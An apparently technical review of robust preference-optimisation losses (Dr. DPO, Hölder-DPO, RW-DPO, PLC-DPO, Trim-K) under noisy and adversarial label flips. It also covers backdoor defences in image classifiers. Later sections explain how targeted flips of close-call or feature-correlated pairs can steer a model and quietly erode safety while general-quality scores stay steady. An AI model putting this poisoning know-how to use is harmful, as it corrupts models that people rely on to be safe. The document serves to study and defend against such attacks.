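The denominator A does not depend on the flipped pairs. As the margin of a flipped pair goes to minus infinity, p^(1/a) goes to zero. Fujisawa and colleagues assume that the gradients of the log-probabilities are bounded, so ∇m is also bounded and the force goes to zero. Dr. DPO is therefore redescending by their definition at any fixed temperature.

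The proof in appendix G starts from the correct gradient, in which the normaliser of the weights is an average over the whole contaminated dataset. But the theorem about influence replaces this with an average over the flipped pairs alone. The weights of the flipped pairs then average 1 however improbable their labels are, so the downweighting disappears from the formula. With a single flipped pair, the numerator and denominator are identical. The correct normaliser approaches the average over clean pairs as ε goes to zero.

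Appendix E, on Hölder-DPO, has no such normaliser. It keeps the factor p^γ, and its conclusion that the influence vanishes is correct. For γ = 1/a, the part that depends on the flipped pair is the same as in the corrected calculation for Dr. DPO. The two methods therefore differ in how strongly they downweight contradicted labels and in whether they estimate a contamination rate.

### Estimating the share of flips

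The estimate comes from multiplying the model's probabilities by a free scale factor. If flipped pairs contribute nothing to the divergence, the data look like the clean distribution times 1 − ε, so the best scale factor should equal 1 − ε. This relies on the tail-contamination assumption that, near the true model, the average of p^γ over flipped pairs is close to zero. With γ = 2 and a true margin of 4, a flipped pair has p² = 0.0003, which is small enough. With a true margin of 0.5, a flipped pair has p² = 0.14, compared with 0.39 if the same pair is labelled correctly.

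Computed directly from the training data, the scale factor always comes out at 1 or more, which would imply no contamination. Fujisawa and colleagues correct this by multiplying it by the average probability:

estimated ε = 1 − (average of p) · (average of p^γ) / (average of p^(1+γ))

If every p is 0 or 1, the formula returns the share of labels that the model contradicts. Otherwise, it measures how unevenly the model fits the labels. Before training, every p is one half, so the estimate is zero whatever the true rate. The estimate also counts honest disagreement as contamination. If every pair has a true margin of 1, nobody has flipped a label and the model's probabilities are correct, the estimate at γ = 2 is still 14%. If the model's margins then keep growing, the estimate approaches 27%, the full share of honest minority votes.

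Hölder-DPO sorts the pairs by p and flags the lowest ones as suspects, using the estimated rate of flipped labels to decide how many to flag. Since the DPO loss is −log p, this is the same as ranking by loss, which could be done with a model trained by any of these methods. Hölder-DPO adds a model that has learned less from the flips and a rule for how many pairs to flag.

### When detection looks near-perfect

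Fujisawa and colleagues first tested this on continuations of film reviews. They scored the responses with a sentiment classifier, kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and then flipped labels at random. The estimated flip rate was accurate up to a true rate of 20% but levelled off after that, reaching only 24% when the true rate was 40% and γ = 2. Of the flagged pairs, 93% were flips, but too few pairs were flagged, so they included only about 55% of all the flips.

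Increasing γ to 6 raised the estimate to 41%, and 83% of the flags were correct, so the list included about 86% of the flips. But only someone who knows the true rate can tell that γ = 6 is the better setting. At γ = 8, the estimate overshot to 44%.

Detection was nearly perfect on Golden HH, a version of Anthropic's data in which GPT-4 wrote the preferred responses. This is an unusually easy case because a flipped label favours the older response over GPT-4's, and a model can detect the flip from style alone.

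Hölder-DPO estimated that about 25% of the pairs in the original HH-RLHF data are mislabelled, though the true rate is unknown. Removing the flagged pairs improved the models trained afterwards, whichever loss was used. Models trained with DPO or Dr. DPO on the cleaned data outperformed those trained with Hölder-DPO on the full data.

The paper's two flagged examples are less reassuring. In one, a user asks how to snort cocaine, and in the other, where to hide a camera to spy on someone. Both responses in each pair provide some help, and the annotator chose the less informative one. Fujisawa and colleagues count these labels as flips because a helpful assistant should give more information. But they also note that a model should refuse such requests, and by that standard the annotator was right. The model had presumably learned from the rest of the data that annotators prefer more informative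 answers, and these labels contradict that pattern. Deleting them removes some of the evidence that harmful requests are an exception.

### Reliability weights that can reverse a label

Entropic weights change the balance among all pairs, including those whose labels the model accepts. RW-DPO, which Luo and colleagues published in October 2026, avoids this by using a sparse penalty instead of entropy. Each pair gets a reliability v between 0 and 1, and the probability of the observed label becomes

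v·p + (1 − v)(1 − p)

v can reverse a pair's label, whereas an example weight only scales the pair's loss. At v = 1 the pair counts as in DPO, at v = ½ it has no effect, and below ½ it pushes the model towards the opposite label, with the label fully reversed at v = 0.

If v were free, the model could explain any label by declaring it reversed. Luo and colleagues therefore charge a penalty on u = −log v, which is zero when the label is fully reliable:

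λu − u²/(2κ) up to u = κλ, and constant beyond that

with λ and κ as tuning constants. The penalty starts with slope λ, so a small disagreement is not worth paying for and v stays at exactly 1. Since it levels off, even a complete reversal has a finite price. This creates three regimes. Pairs that the model accepts or contradicts only mildly keep full reliability, those with stronger contradictions get an intermediate value, and the strongest contradictions can lead to reversal.

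If the boundaries between these regimes depended on raw margins, they would shift during training, because margins start at zero and grow as the model learns. Ignoring contradicted labels makes them grow faster. Entropic weights have the same problem. At temperature 1, a pair with margin 1 has 2.7 times the weight of a pair with margin −1, but for margins of 4 and −4 the ratio is 55. A fixed temperature therefore downweights pairs with negative margins more strongly as training continues. The strength of the downweighting also depends on β, which multiplies every margin. Wu and colleagues used a β of 0.1 in their main runs, and Luo and colleagues used 0.01.

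RW-DPO divides each margin by a robust estimate of the margins' standard deviation, based on the median absolute deviation. It doesn't subtract the average, so a negative value still means that the model contradicts the label. The user sets a cut c, and reliability drops below 1 when the standardised margin is below −c. With the settings for the language-model test, c is 0.85, and reliability is about 0.90 at a standardised margin of −1, about 0.64 at −2, and never below 0.54. No label could be reversed in that test, so its results don't show the effect of label reversal, the most distinctive feature of RW-DPO.

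### The first fit

All these methods need a roughly correct model before their weights are informative, because margins of zero give no basis for ranking the pairs. Starting from a plain DPO fit also helps RW-DPO avoid a mirror-image solution that downweights the correct labels. This solution exists because reversing all labels and replacing every v with 1 − v leaves the likelihood unchanged. The penalty makes this solution score worse, but an algorithm that starts near it may stay there. Flips that follow a pattern can therefore do more damage than random ones, by pulling the first fit in the wrong direction.

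In the language-model test, the first 7% of the updates were plain DPO. Flags also improved with more training. After one epoch, between 17% and 42% of them were correct, depending on the flip rate, and after two epochs between 24% and 50%. (The one-epoch runs used a lower cut of 0.5, which flags more pairs, so longer training may not deserve all the credit.)

### What the other losses assume

Two older methods correct for a single flip rate c that the user has to supply. Conservative DPO, or cDPO, replaces the loss ℓ(m) with

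(1 − c)ℓ(m) + cℓ(−m)

which amounts to training on a softened label. rDPO instead uses

[(1 − c)ℓ(m) − cℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2c)

If c is the true rate of random flips, the expected value of the rDPO loss equals the DPO loss on the original labels. Fujisawa and colleagues print the cDPO loss with a minus sign, which would make it a multiple of the rDPO loss. Neither cDPO nor rDPO identifies which labels are wrong.

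The next three descriptions come from Luo and colleagues. ROPO assigns non-negative weights within a fixed budget, so it can discard a pair but not reverse it. R3M adds a separate correction to each pair's margin and penalises the absolute size of the corrections, which keeps most of them at zero. Its theory requires the share of corrupted pairs to shrink to zero as the dataset grows, which is unlikely if annotators keep making mistakes at the same rate. FA-DPO uses a logistic regression on a pair's properties to predict the probability that its label was flipped, and is consistent only if that regression is correctly specified. Dr. DPO's weights differ from pair to pair, although Luo and colleagues group it with the methods that treat all comparisons alike.

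*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) allows for ties as well as clean and flipped pairs. In a tie, neither response deserves a strong preference. The method standardises each pair's margin and converts it into clean, flip and tie shares that add up to 1. The clean share weights the ordinary DPO loss, the flip share weights the loss for the reversed label, and the tie share weights a loss that pulls the margin towards zero. Training starts with plain DPO, and the correction applies more strongly when one share dominates.

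Cho and colleagues subtract the running average when they standardise the margin. If the average margin is 1 and the standard deviation is 1, a pair with margin 0.5 has a standardised margin of −0.5. The method treats this as evidence that the label is flipped, although the model agrees with the label. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO had an average win rate of 60.5% against DPO, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. The results varied a lot. On HH-RLHF prompts, PLC-DPO won 65% of comparisons with a 7-billion-parameter model but only 46% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

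### Simulations and a language model

Luo and colleagues first compared methods in simulations in which the margin is a linear function of known features. When flips affected only clear-cut pairs, with true margins of at least 3.5, RW-DPO flagged 95% of them and 0.8% of the clean pairs, and 91% of its flags were correct. PLC-DPO caught 99% of the flips but also flagged 15% of the clean pairs, so only 35% of its flags were correct. (PLC-DPO doesn't make explicit decisions about flips. Luo and colleagues counted a pair as flagged when its flip share was the largest.)

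These conditions favour detection because the model has the right form and the researchers tuned every method on a validation set with clean labels, which someone with a suspect dataset may not have. When the flips extended to pairs with true margins as low as 1.5, RW-DPO's detection rate dropped to 70%.

They then fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, after flipping up to 30% of the labels at random. They gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. A separate reward model compared each trained model's answers with those of a model trained by DPO on the unflipped labels. The table shows the percentage win rates after two epochs, averaged over three runs.

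| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | Mean with flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | 40.7 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 | 36.8 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 | 45.3 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 54.1 |

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO are practically tied, and neither gets worse as the share of flips rises. If one judged only by this table, both would seem to have solved the problem. RW-DPO's flags tell a different story:

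| Flip rate | Pairs flagged | Flips caught | Clean pairs flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.8% | 30.8% | 10.8% | 24% |
| 20% | 15.2% | 30.7% | 11.4% | 40% |
| 30% | 17.9% | 29.6% | 12.9% | 50% |

About 70% of the flipped pairs kept full reliability. The flags are more accurate than random selection, which would be right 20% of the time at a 20% flip rate, but they would make a poor list of labels to delete or reverse. Luo and colleagues proved their theorems on finding flips for the linear model, and they point out that the theorems cover neither these settings nor the training procedure used for the language model.

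### Why the datasets differ

The size of the margins explains most of the gap between Golden HH and UltraFeedback. Suppose that every pair has the same true margin, that the model knows it exactly, and that we flag every label that favours the worse response. The only errors then come from honest minority votes. With 20% of the labels flipped at random, we would get:

| True margin | Flips caught | Clean pairs flagged | Flags that are correct |
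|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 38% | 29% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 40% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 65% |
| 4 | 98% | 2% | 93% |

The same rule can therefore look weak or excellent even when it is applied without mistakes. The film-review test is even easier than its margins suggest, because a classifier determined the original labels, so every label that went against its scores was a flip rather than an honest minority preference.

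Real models also make errors. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs with unflipped labels, the RW-DPO model trained with 20% flips agreed with the label only 63% of the time. If it agreed equally often with the original labels of its training pairs, and we flagged every label it contradicted, only 30% of the flags would be correct. RW-DPO raises this to 40% by flagging only the labels that the model contradicts more strongly.

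Wu and colleagues' DPO model, trained on the original HH-RLHF data, agreed with 64% of the held-out labels, so the estimate that 25% of this dataset is noise has a similar problem. Flipped labels, honest disagreement and the model's own mistakes all produce low probabilities, and the estimate doesn't distinguish between them.

### Better models without better detection

The comparison between RW-DPO and PLC-DPO is the clearest evidence that a good win rate doesn't require finding the flips. Luo and colleagues measured where each method's corrections went. With 20% of the labels flipped, 43% of RW-DPO's total correction fell on flipped pairs. For PLC-DPO the figure was 20%, exactly what one would expect if it had spread its correction at random, and the same was true at the other flip rates. Yet the two methods had the same average win rate. (Luo and colleagues had to reconstruct PLC-DPO's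 corrections from the final model, so they may have been better targeted earlier in training.)

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO also helped when no labels had been flipped. After one epoch on the original data, their win rates against the two-epoch DPO model were 48.8% and 48.5%, compared with 37.8% for plain DPO. UltraFeedback may contain natural errors, but a gain of about 11 points without any added flips suggests that these losses also improve training in some other way. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, Dr. DPO had a win rate of 56.7% with no labels reversed and 61.7% with 40% reversed, although perfectly undoing the damage from the reversed labels would only have brought it back to 56.7%.

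One possible explanation is that the losses affect how far a model moves in a fixed number of training steps. Wu and colleagues found that random flips slow DPO's movement away from the reference model. In the simulations by Luo and colleagues, random flips raised DPO's average error in the direction of the preferences from 0.150 radians, for a fit on the correct labels, to 0.383. RW-DPO reduced this error only to 0.378. It mainly improved the estimate of the preferences' strength, which the flips had made too low. A method can correct that estimate without knowing which labels are wrong, as rDPO did. This explanation is incomplete, since with 40% flips the Dr. DPO model ended up slightly closer to the reference than the DPO model did.

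Which method coped best with the flips also depends on the measure of quality. Averaged over the three flip rates, cDPO had the highest accuracy on clean held-out pairs (66.2%) but the lowest win rate (36.8%). RW-DPO had the highest win rate, but its accuracy was 63.0%, below DPO's 65.2%.

The improvement from cleaning HH-RLHF is ambiguous for a similar reason. The 25% of pairs with the lowest probabilities include both mislabelled pairs and correctly labelled pairs that are difficult for the model. Gao and colleagues had already obtained better models by dropping difficult pairs, so removing either kind could explain the improvement. To separate the two effects, researchers could have people check the flagged pairs, then remove only the confirmed errors in one run and an equal number of difficult but correctly labelled pairs in another.

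## What happens when someone flips preference labels on purpose?

Random flips do limited damage because they have no common direction. Under Dr. DPO at temperature 1, they cancel out in large samples, and rDPO can correct for them given their rate. An attacker can make every flip favour the same thing, and can choose the pairs that the weights protect least.

Let p be the probability that the model gives to a flipped label. With entropic weights at temperature a, the pair's pull on the model is proportional to

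(1 − p) · p^(1/a)

This peaks at p = 1/(1 + a). The largest possible pull is therefore 0.25 at temperature 1, where p is one half, and about 0.15 at temperature 0.5, where p is two thirds. (These figures leave out the normaliser of the weights. The pull also scales with the difference between the two responses' features, the numbers by which the model represents them.)

### Close calls are the blind spot

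The weights protect best against flipped labels to which the model already gives a low probability. The Sydney label, with a probability of 0.12, has a pull of 0.10 at temperature 1, compared with 0.88 under plain DPO. A flipped close call has the maximum pull, 0.25, so moderate outliers do the most harm, as they do with squared losses.

A flipped label can matter a great deal even when the model rates the two responses about equally. Suppose two equally helpful answers to a question about buying a phone recommend different brands. The model favours neither brand, so p is about one half, but the features of the two responses may be far apart. Flipping the label teaches the model to prefer a brand, and a single vote is not enough to detect the flip.

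Entropic weights can even make such an attack more effective. Suppose honest annotators split evenly between the brands, and somebody flips 10% of the labels on these pairs to favour brand A, so that 60% now favour A. Plain DPO learns to predict A 60% of the time. With entropic weights, the prediction rises to 63% at temperature 4 and 69% at temperature 2, and it approaches 100% at temperature 1. Once the model favours A, the honest labels for B have the higher loss, so entropic weighting downweights them.

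Early in training, every pair is a close call, so flipped labels influence the first fit as much as they would under plain DPO.

### Flips that depend on a feature

Luo and colleagues tested RW-DPO, which treats labels as less reliable when the model contradicts them, on a mild version of this problem. In their simulation, flips were most common on pairs with a high value of a feature unrelated to the true preference, as if an annotator were biased. These flips changed the direction of the preferences that DPO learned when the features were skewed, but not when they followed a symmetric bell curve.

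The table shows the results for skewed features. The relative error is the distance between the estimated and true coefficients, divided by the length of the true coefficient vector. The angle measures only the error in the estimate's direction.

| Flip rate | Relative error, DPO | Relative error, RW-DPO | Angle, DPO | Angle, RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.407 | 0.266 | 15.9° | 13.9° |
| 20% | 0.602 | 0.388 | 24.3° | 21.5° |
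| 30% | 0.759 | 0.599 | 37.0° | 35.8° |
| 40% | 0.897 | 0.852 | 58.2° | 58.6° |
| Mean | 0.666 | 0.526 | 33.9° | 32.4° |

A fit to the correct labels had an angle of 8.8°. On average, RW-DPO therefore undid only about 6% of the damage to the direction, although it did better at low flip rates (28% at a flip rate of 10%). Most of the improvement in relative error came from correcting the strength of the preferences, which the flips had made too low, but strength matters less than direction for ranking responses.

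The theory behind RW-DPO assumes that the first DPO fit points in the right direction. Luo and colleagues note that a minority of flips can break this condition. Suppose an attacker flips the pairs on which some other set of preferences disagrees with the true one. The reported labels then agree with the other preferences, DPO moves towards them, and RW-DPO stays near that solution because few labels contradict it. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, flipping 10% of clear-cut labels this way rotates the preference direction by 18°. Any method that looks for labels that disagree with the rest has the same difficulty, since the flipped labels are consistent with one another and with most of the unflipped ones.

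### Ranking pairs by potential harm

A defence can avoid needing a good first fit by ignoring the labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) ranks pairs by how much harm flipping their labels could do, whether or not anyone has flipped them.

Their analysis is for log-linear models. A fixed encoder turns each prompt and response into a feature vector ψ(x, y) with a length of at most 1, and the model's probability for a response is proportional to exp(θ·ψ(x, y)). Training changes only θ. Write v for the features of the preferred response minus those of the other one. If the reference model has the same form with parameters θ_ref, the margin is

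m = β(θ − θ_ref)·v

and the gradient of the DPO loss is

−β σ(−m) v

Flipping the label changes the sign of both v and m, which makes the gradient β σ(m) v. The difference between the two is

β[σ(m) + σ(−m)]v = βv

because σ(m) and σ(−m) add up to 1. The current model has dropped out, so a flip shifts the gradient by the same vector at every point in training. The length of this vector, s = β|v|, is the pair's impact score. Reversing v does not change its length, so a defender can compute the score from data that may already contain flips.

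A high score means only that the encoder gives the two responses very different features. It isn't evidence that the label is wrong. In the planted router pair, one response ends with a link to a stranger's website. If the responses are otherwise alike, the encoder may place them close together, and the pair then gets a low score even though the model learns something dangerous from its label.

### Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K

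Both methods need an upper limit K on the number of flips. Trim-K sorts the N pairs by impact score, removes the K highest, and runs ordinary DPO on the rest. This is hard trimming that ranks pairs by potential harm instead of loss.

Soft-Trim-K keeps all the pairs but lowers the weight of the top K. If r is a pair's rank, with 1 for the highest score, its weight is

w = exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ) for r ≤ K, and w = 1 for all other pairs

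where τ is a temperature measured in ranks. With K = 3 and τ = 2, the three highest-scoring pairs get weights of 0.22, 0.37 and 0.61. As τ approaches zero the method turns into Trim-K, and as τ grows it turns into plain DPO.

These weights are exponential, like entropic weights, but they depend on rank and stay fixed during training. An attacker therefore can't raise the weight of planted pairs by including enough of them for the model to learn the pattern, as in the router example, where all twenty pairs fit well. But the weights also can't improve as the model learns, so a correctly labelled pair with very different responses loses weight permanently, even though such pairs are often informative.

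The main tests used 160,000 pairs, with K set to 48,000 and τ to 20,000. The highest-scoring pair had a weight of 0.09, the pair in the middle of the top K had 0.30, and the last one before the cut had almost 1. The weights added up to about 130,000, compared with 112,000 for Trim-K. The soft method thus kept more information, but it left the average pair in the top K with 38% of its weight.

### What the theorem guarantees

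Yang and colleagues measure success by how close the training gradient stays to that of plain DPO on the full, clean dataset. They split the gap into two parts. The clean bias is the change that trimming or reweighting would cause even if every label were correct. The surviving attack is what the flips still contribute after the defence.

For Trim-K, let δ be the highest score among the pairs that remain. At most K flips can survive, each shifts the sum of the gradients by no more than δ, and the average is over N − K pairs. For every set of at most K flips, and every model within a bounded region around the reference, the gap is therefore at most

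B + Kδ/(N − K)

where B is the largest clean bias in that region. B depends on the clean labels, which the defender doesn't know, but the scores alone limit it:

B ≤ (Kδ + S)/N

where S is the sum of the K highest scores. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the defence.

However, the version of the bound that uses only the scores never shows an advantage over plain DPO. Plain DPO has no clean bias, and K flips can shift its average gradient by at most S/N. The bound for Trim-K is the same S/N plus two more terms. Yang and colleagues say the theorem does not rank methods or predict which will do best against a particular attack.

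Trimming can still help when a few pairs have most of the potential impact. Suppose that β is 1, one of ten pairs has a score of 2 and the others have scores of 0.2. A single flip can shift the average gradient of plain DPO by 0.20. With K = 1, Trim-K removes the high-scoring pair, and a flip among the others can shift the average by 0.02. The clean bias at the start of training, when each pair's gradient is half its score, is at most 0.11, so the total is at most 0.13, compared with 0.20 for plain DPO. But if all ten pairs had the same score, trimming would discard a tenth of the data and slightly increase the influence of each remaining flip.

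For Soft-Trim-K, the surviving attack is at most the sum of the K largest products of weight and score, divided by the sum of all weights. This exact limit is easy to compute. To get a closed formula, Yang and colleagues replace every weight in the top K with the largest one, exp(−1/τ). At τ = 20,000 that weight is 0.99995, so the formula includes almost none of the downweighting in the top K. It also adds another K flips outside the top K. If every score equalled s, the closed bound on the total gap would be 1.20s, compared with 1.03s for Trim-K and 0.30s for plain DPO. The clean gradient can't be longer than s, so a bound of 1.20s is almost uninformative.

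A second theorem shows that if gradient descent stays in the bounded region, the distance between the attacked and the clean parameters never exceeds the gradient gap divided by μ, the curvature of the loss in its flattest direction. Without some curvature, a constant error in the gradient could push the model farther off at every step. But μ can be very small. In the main tests, which used 384 features and β = 1, μ is at most 1/384 if training can move the model in all 384 directions. The bound on the distance is then at least 384 times the bound on the gradient gap.

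Adding a penalty of (λ/2)|θ − θ_ref|², which pulls the model back towards the reference, increases the curvature and makes the denominator μ + λ. The numerator also grows, by up to λ times the radius of the region, because the penalty changes the result even when nobody has flipped a label.

### Tests with 30% of the labels flipped

The main tests used Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit comments. Yang and colleagues trained a log-linear model on features from a small, frozen text encoder, rather than training a full language model. They flipped 30% of the training labels, which they call a severe stress test, and gave the defences the exact number of flipped labels.

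The pairs to flip were chosen at random, by highest impact score, or to move the model towards a particular target. The table shows the divergence between each trained model and one trained by DPO on clean data, averaged over held-out prompts with 100 candidate responses each. Zero means the flips made no difference. The divergence doesn't measure how good the responses are. "Penalty" means the pull towards the reference.

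| Method | Random flips | Highest-impact pairs | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Dr. DPO, temperature 1 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| rDPO, true flip rate | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

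When the flips hit the highest-impact pairs, Trim-K reduced the divergence by 88% and Soft-Trim-K by 59%. This is the best possible case for Trim-K, because the attacker flipped exactly the pairs it removes. An attacker who expected this defence would have chosen other pairs. The divergence of 0.018 that remained after Trim-K is the clean bias, because trimming the same pairs from clean data gave the same figure. Soft-Trim-K on clean data gave 0.007.

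The targeted attack is a better test. Trim-K removed only 42% of the flipped pairs, about 20,000, along with nearly 28,000 clean ones, and a quarter of the remaining labels were still flipped. Without the penalty, both methods did worse than plain DPO, presumably because they removed too much of the clean data that counteracted the attack.

With the penalty, Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K did better than plain DPO, but most of the improvement came from the penalty, which reduced the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130 by itself. Adding Trim-K reduced it by a further 9.3%, and adding Soft-Trim-K instead reduced it by 4.9%. These small gains seem to come from the impact scores. When Yang and colleagues removed the same number of pairs at random, or shuffled the soft weights, the result under the targeted attack was worse in all ten trials. On clean data and with random flips, the random versions were better.

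On clean data, the penalty caused a divergence of 0.069, nearly four times as much as trimming 30% of the pairs did. It also more than doubled the divergence under random flips. A developer would want to use the penalty if they expected a large, coordinated attack, but not if they expected careless labelling.

Dr. DPO, which is entropic weighting at temperature 1, did much worse than undefended DPO under both deliberate attacks. Its divergence was 2.7 times as high when flips hit the highest-impact pairs and 3.7 times as high under the targeted attack. Yang and colleagues explain that fitting the attacked labels can make the opposing clean labels harder to fit, so the weights come to favour the attacked labels, as in the phone example. The parameter distances are consistent with this explanation. Plain DPO ended up 31 units from the clean solution, while Dr. DPO and rDPO ended up 54 to 58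 units away, farther than the attacker's target at 40 units.

rDPO's performance depended heavily on whether the label errors were of the kind it assumes. Given the correct flip rate in both cases, it was by far the best method against random flips, with a quarter of DPO's divergence, but the worst against the targeted attack.

The experiment also included two losses from *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, one of which gives more weight to pairs with high loss. Under the targeted attack, they had the lowest divergences, 0.103 and 0.107, but their divergences were between 0.089 and 0.107 in every condition, including clean data. One of them penalises distance from the reference, so part of this stability may come from learning less from all labels, including correct ones.

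### Models that are not log-linear

In a neural network, flipping a label still shifts the gradient by a vector whose length is the same whichever direction the label is flipped. But the vector now depends on the model's parameters, so a ranking computed before training can become outdated. The stability proof also no longer applies, because the loss is generally not convex.

Yang and colleagues tried the methods on a network with eight hidden units and 272 parameters, trained on 6,000 pairs after a targeted attack had flipped 30% of the labels. The pattern was the same as before. The divergence was 0.213 for plain DPO and 0.141 with the penalty. Adding Trim-K to the penalty lowered it to 0.115, and adding Soft-Trim-K lowered it to 0.128. Trimming without the penalty gave 0.297, which is higher than plain DPO.

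Recomputing the scores every 500 steps improved Trim-K with the penalty slightly, from 0.115 to 0.106, but after the last update the top K still contained fewer than half of the flipped pairs. This network is far smaller than a language model with billions of parameters, for which every update of the scores would require a gradient computation for each pair.

### Misjudging the number of flips

The guarantee holds only if K is at least the true number of flips, which a developer will rarely know. If K is too high, the defence discards or downweights clean pairs.

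The choice of K mattered less in practice than the theory suggests, as long as the penalty was present. Yang and colleagues ran a targeted attack on 20% of the labels in samples of 6,000 pairs from three datasets and varied the assumed share. The table shows the results for Trim-K. The divergence here is calculated over only the two responses in each held-out pair, so these figures are not comparable with the earlier ones.

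| Assumed share of flips | Reddit data | Reddit data, with penalty | HH-RLHF | HH-RLHF, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.074 | 0.039 | 0.082 | 0.064 |
| 4% | 0.079 | 0.039 | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 16% | 0.088 | 0.038 | 0.098 | 0.064 |
| 32% | 0.089 | 0.036 | 0.110 | 0.063 |

The pattern was similar on UltraFeedback. With the penalty, trimming no pairs (an assumed share of zero) worked almost as well as any other setting. Without the penalty, trimming more pairs generally made results worse.

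Choosing K by validation does not reveal how many labels someone has flipped. In tests where 20% of labels were flipped, Yang and colleagues picked the K that brought the model closest, on held-out prompts, to one trained on clean labels. For methods without the penalty, that value was zero in 16 of 18 cases. For methods with it, the value was 32%, the highest available, in 15 of 18. A developer who already had a model trained on clean labels to compare against would also not need the defence.

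Whether to defend depends on the size of the attack. With K set correctly, DPO with the penalty did better than plain DPO on all three datasets when the attacker flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, but worse on all three when they flipped 5%. On the Reddit data, for example, the divergence under the 5% attack was 0.015 for plain DPO and 0.030 with the penalty, with or without trimming. The smaller attacks also ended further from their target, so the defence had less damage to prevent.

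### A few hundred flips can be enough

Flipping 5% of the labels may have little effect on a model's overall behaviour but seriously damage it in one area. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) flipped a small number of selected labels in about 102,000 preference pairs on safety, then trained reward models on the data. A reward model scores responses, and developers use its scores to train chat models. The table shows the effect on a reward model with 1 billion parameters, measured on the safety and chat parts of a standard benchmark.

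| Share of labels flipped | Safety, selected flips | Chat, selected flips | Safety, random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 92.3 |
| 0.5% | 83.1 | 89.1 | 93.2 |
| 1% | 79.7 | 89.1 | 91.9 |
| 2.5% | 78.1 | 87.7 | 92.0 |
| 5% | 71.8 | 91.3 | 92.8 |

Deliberately flipping 0.5% of the labels, or about 510 pairs, lowered the model's safety score by nine points. Ten times as many random flips had no visible effect. A larger model, with 3 billion parameters, lost eight points at the same flip rate, so it was not much more resistant. The chat scores barely changed, so a developer who checked only general quality would not have noticed the damage.

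These results are for reward models, and a model trained by DPO might react differently. Shi and colleagues also didn't test whether downweighting pairs by loss would have limited the damage. Changing a model's behaviour everywhere may be much harder than changing it in one area. Yang and colleagues cite a proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker may need to add many pairs to a dataset to steer a model to a chosen target.

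The share of flipped labels is therefore a poor measure of the danger, so it is hard to set K or a contamination limit from an estimate of label quality. Hölder-DPO's contamination estimate for HH-RLHF was 25%, and trimming a quarter of the data to stop a few hundred flips would be very wasteful. Limits on the average gradient have a similar weakness. In a log-linear model, flipping 0.5% of the labels can shift the average gradient by at most 0.01β, since no impact score exceeds 2β. That limit is the same whether the 510 flips are spread across every topic or all concern one.

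## Do poisoned fine-tuning examples look like outliers?

Entropic weights protect a model only from examples that it fits badly. Take the five examples with losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 3.0 again, but suppose somebody planted the last one and the model has already learned it, so its loss is now 0.1. At temperature 1, the planted example gets 24% of the weight, which is more than an equal share. Lowering the temperature to 0.2, which reduced its weight to almost nothing when its loss was 3.0, now helps the attacker by raising its weight to 43%.

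Setting the contamination limit correctly doesn't prevent this. One example in five is bad, so the correct limit is 20%. An entropy floor with that limit gives a temperature of about 0.2, and the planted example again gets 43% of the weight. Hard trimming with the same limit removes the clean example with loss 0.5, which raises the planted example's share to 25%.

### Backdoors that a network learns first

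Planted examples often have low losses, at least in image classifiers. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, planted backdoors in 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, using nine attacks, and tracked the losses during ordinary training. In all nine cases, the average loss fell much faster on the planted images than on the clean ones. In six, the average loss on the planted images was almost zero after two epochs.

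Loss probably falls faster on poisoned examples because a trigger is a simple and reliable cue for the attacker's chosen class, whereas telling cats from dogs takes many features. The drop was also faster for the more successful attacks. Li, Koren and colleagues regard this fast learning as a basic weakness of backdoors, because an attacker whose trigger is hard to learn has to plant more examples.

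Their defence, anti-backdoor learning, treats low loss as the warning sign. It trains for 100 epochs in two stages. During the first 20 epochs, it minimises

average of sign(ℓ_i − γ) · ℓ_i, with γ = 0.5

The sign is negative when an example's loss is below 0.5, so training pushes that loss back up. This keeps clean examples near the threshold, while planted ones, which the network learns faster, tend to escape below it. After epoch 20, the 1% of examples with the lowest losses become the suspects. The second stage minimises

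average loss on the other examples − average loss on the suspects

Unlearning the suspects gives them negative weight, which entropic weighting doesn't allow. This is how a list of 500 suspects can counteract 5,000 planted images. The planted images share a trigger, so unlearning the link between trigger and class on some of them weakens it for all. Giving those 500 a weight of zero would leave 4,500 planted images from which the model could learn the backdoor.

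The table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's chosen class, and the accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Dataset | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, anti-backdoor learning | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, anti-backdoor learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ten attacks | 97.7% | 7.7% | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs), five attacks | 99.4% | 7.3% | 96.8% | 95.3% |
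| ImageNet subset, four attacks | 99.6% | 6.0% | 85.5% | 86.9% |

On CIFAR-10 data with no planted images, the method lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. It was weakest against an attack that combines features of several images, and that attack still succeeded 30% of the time.

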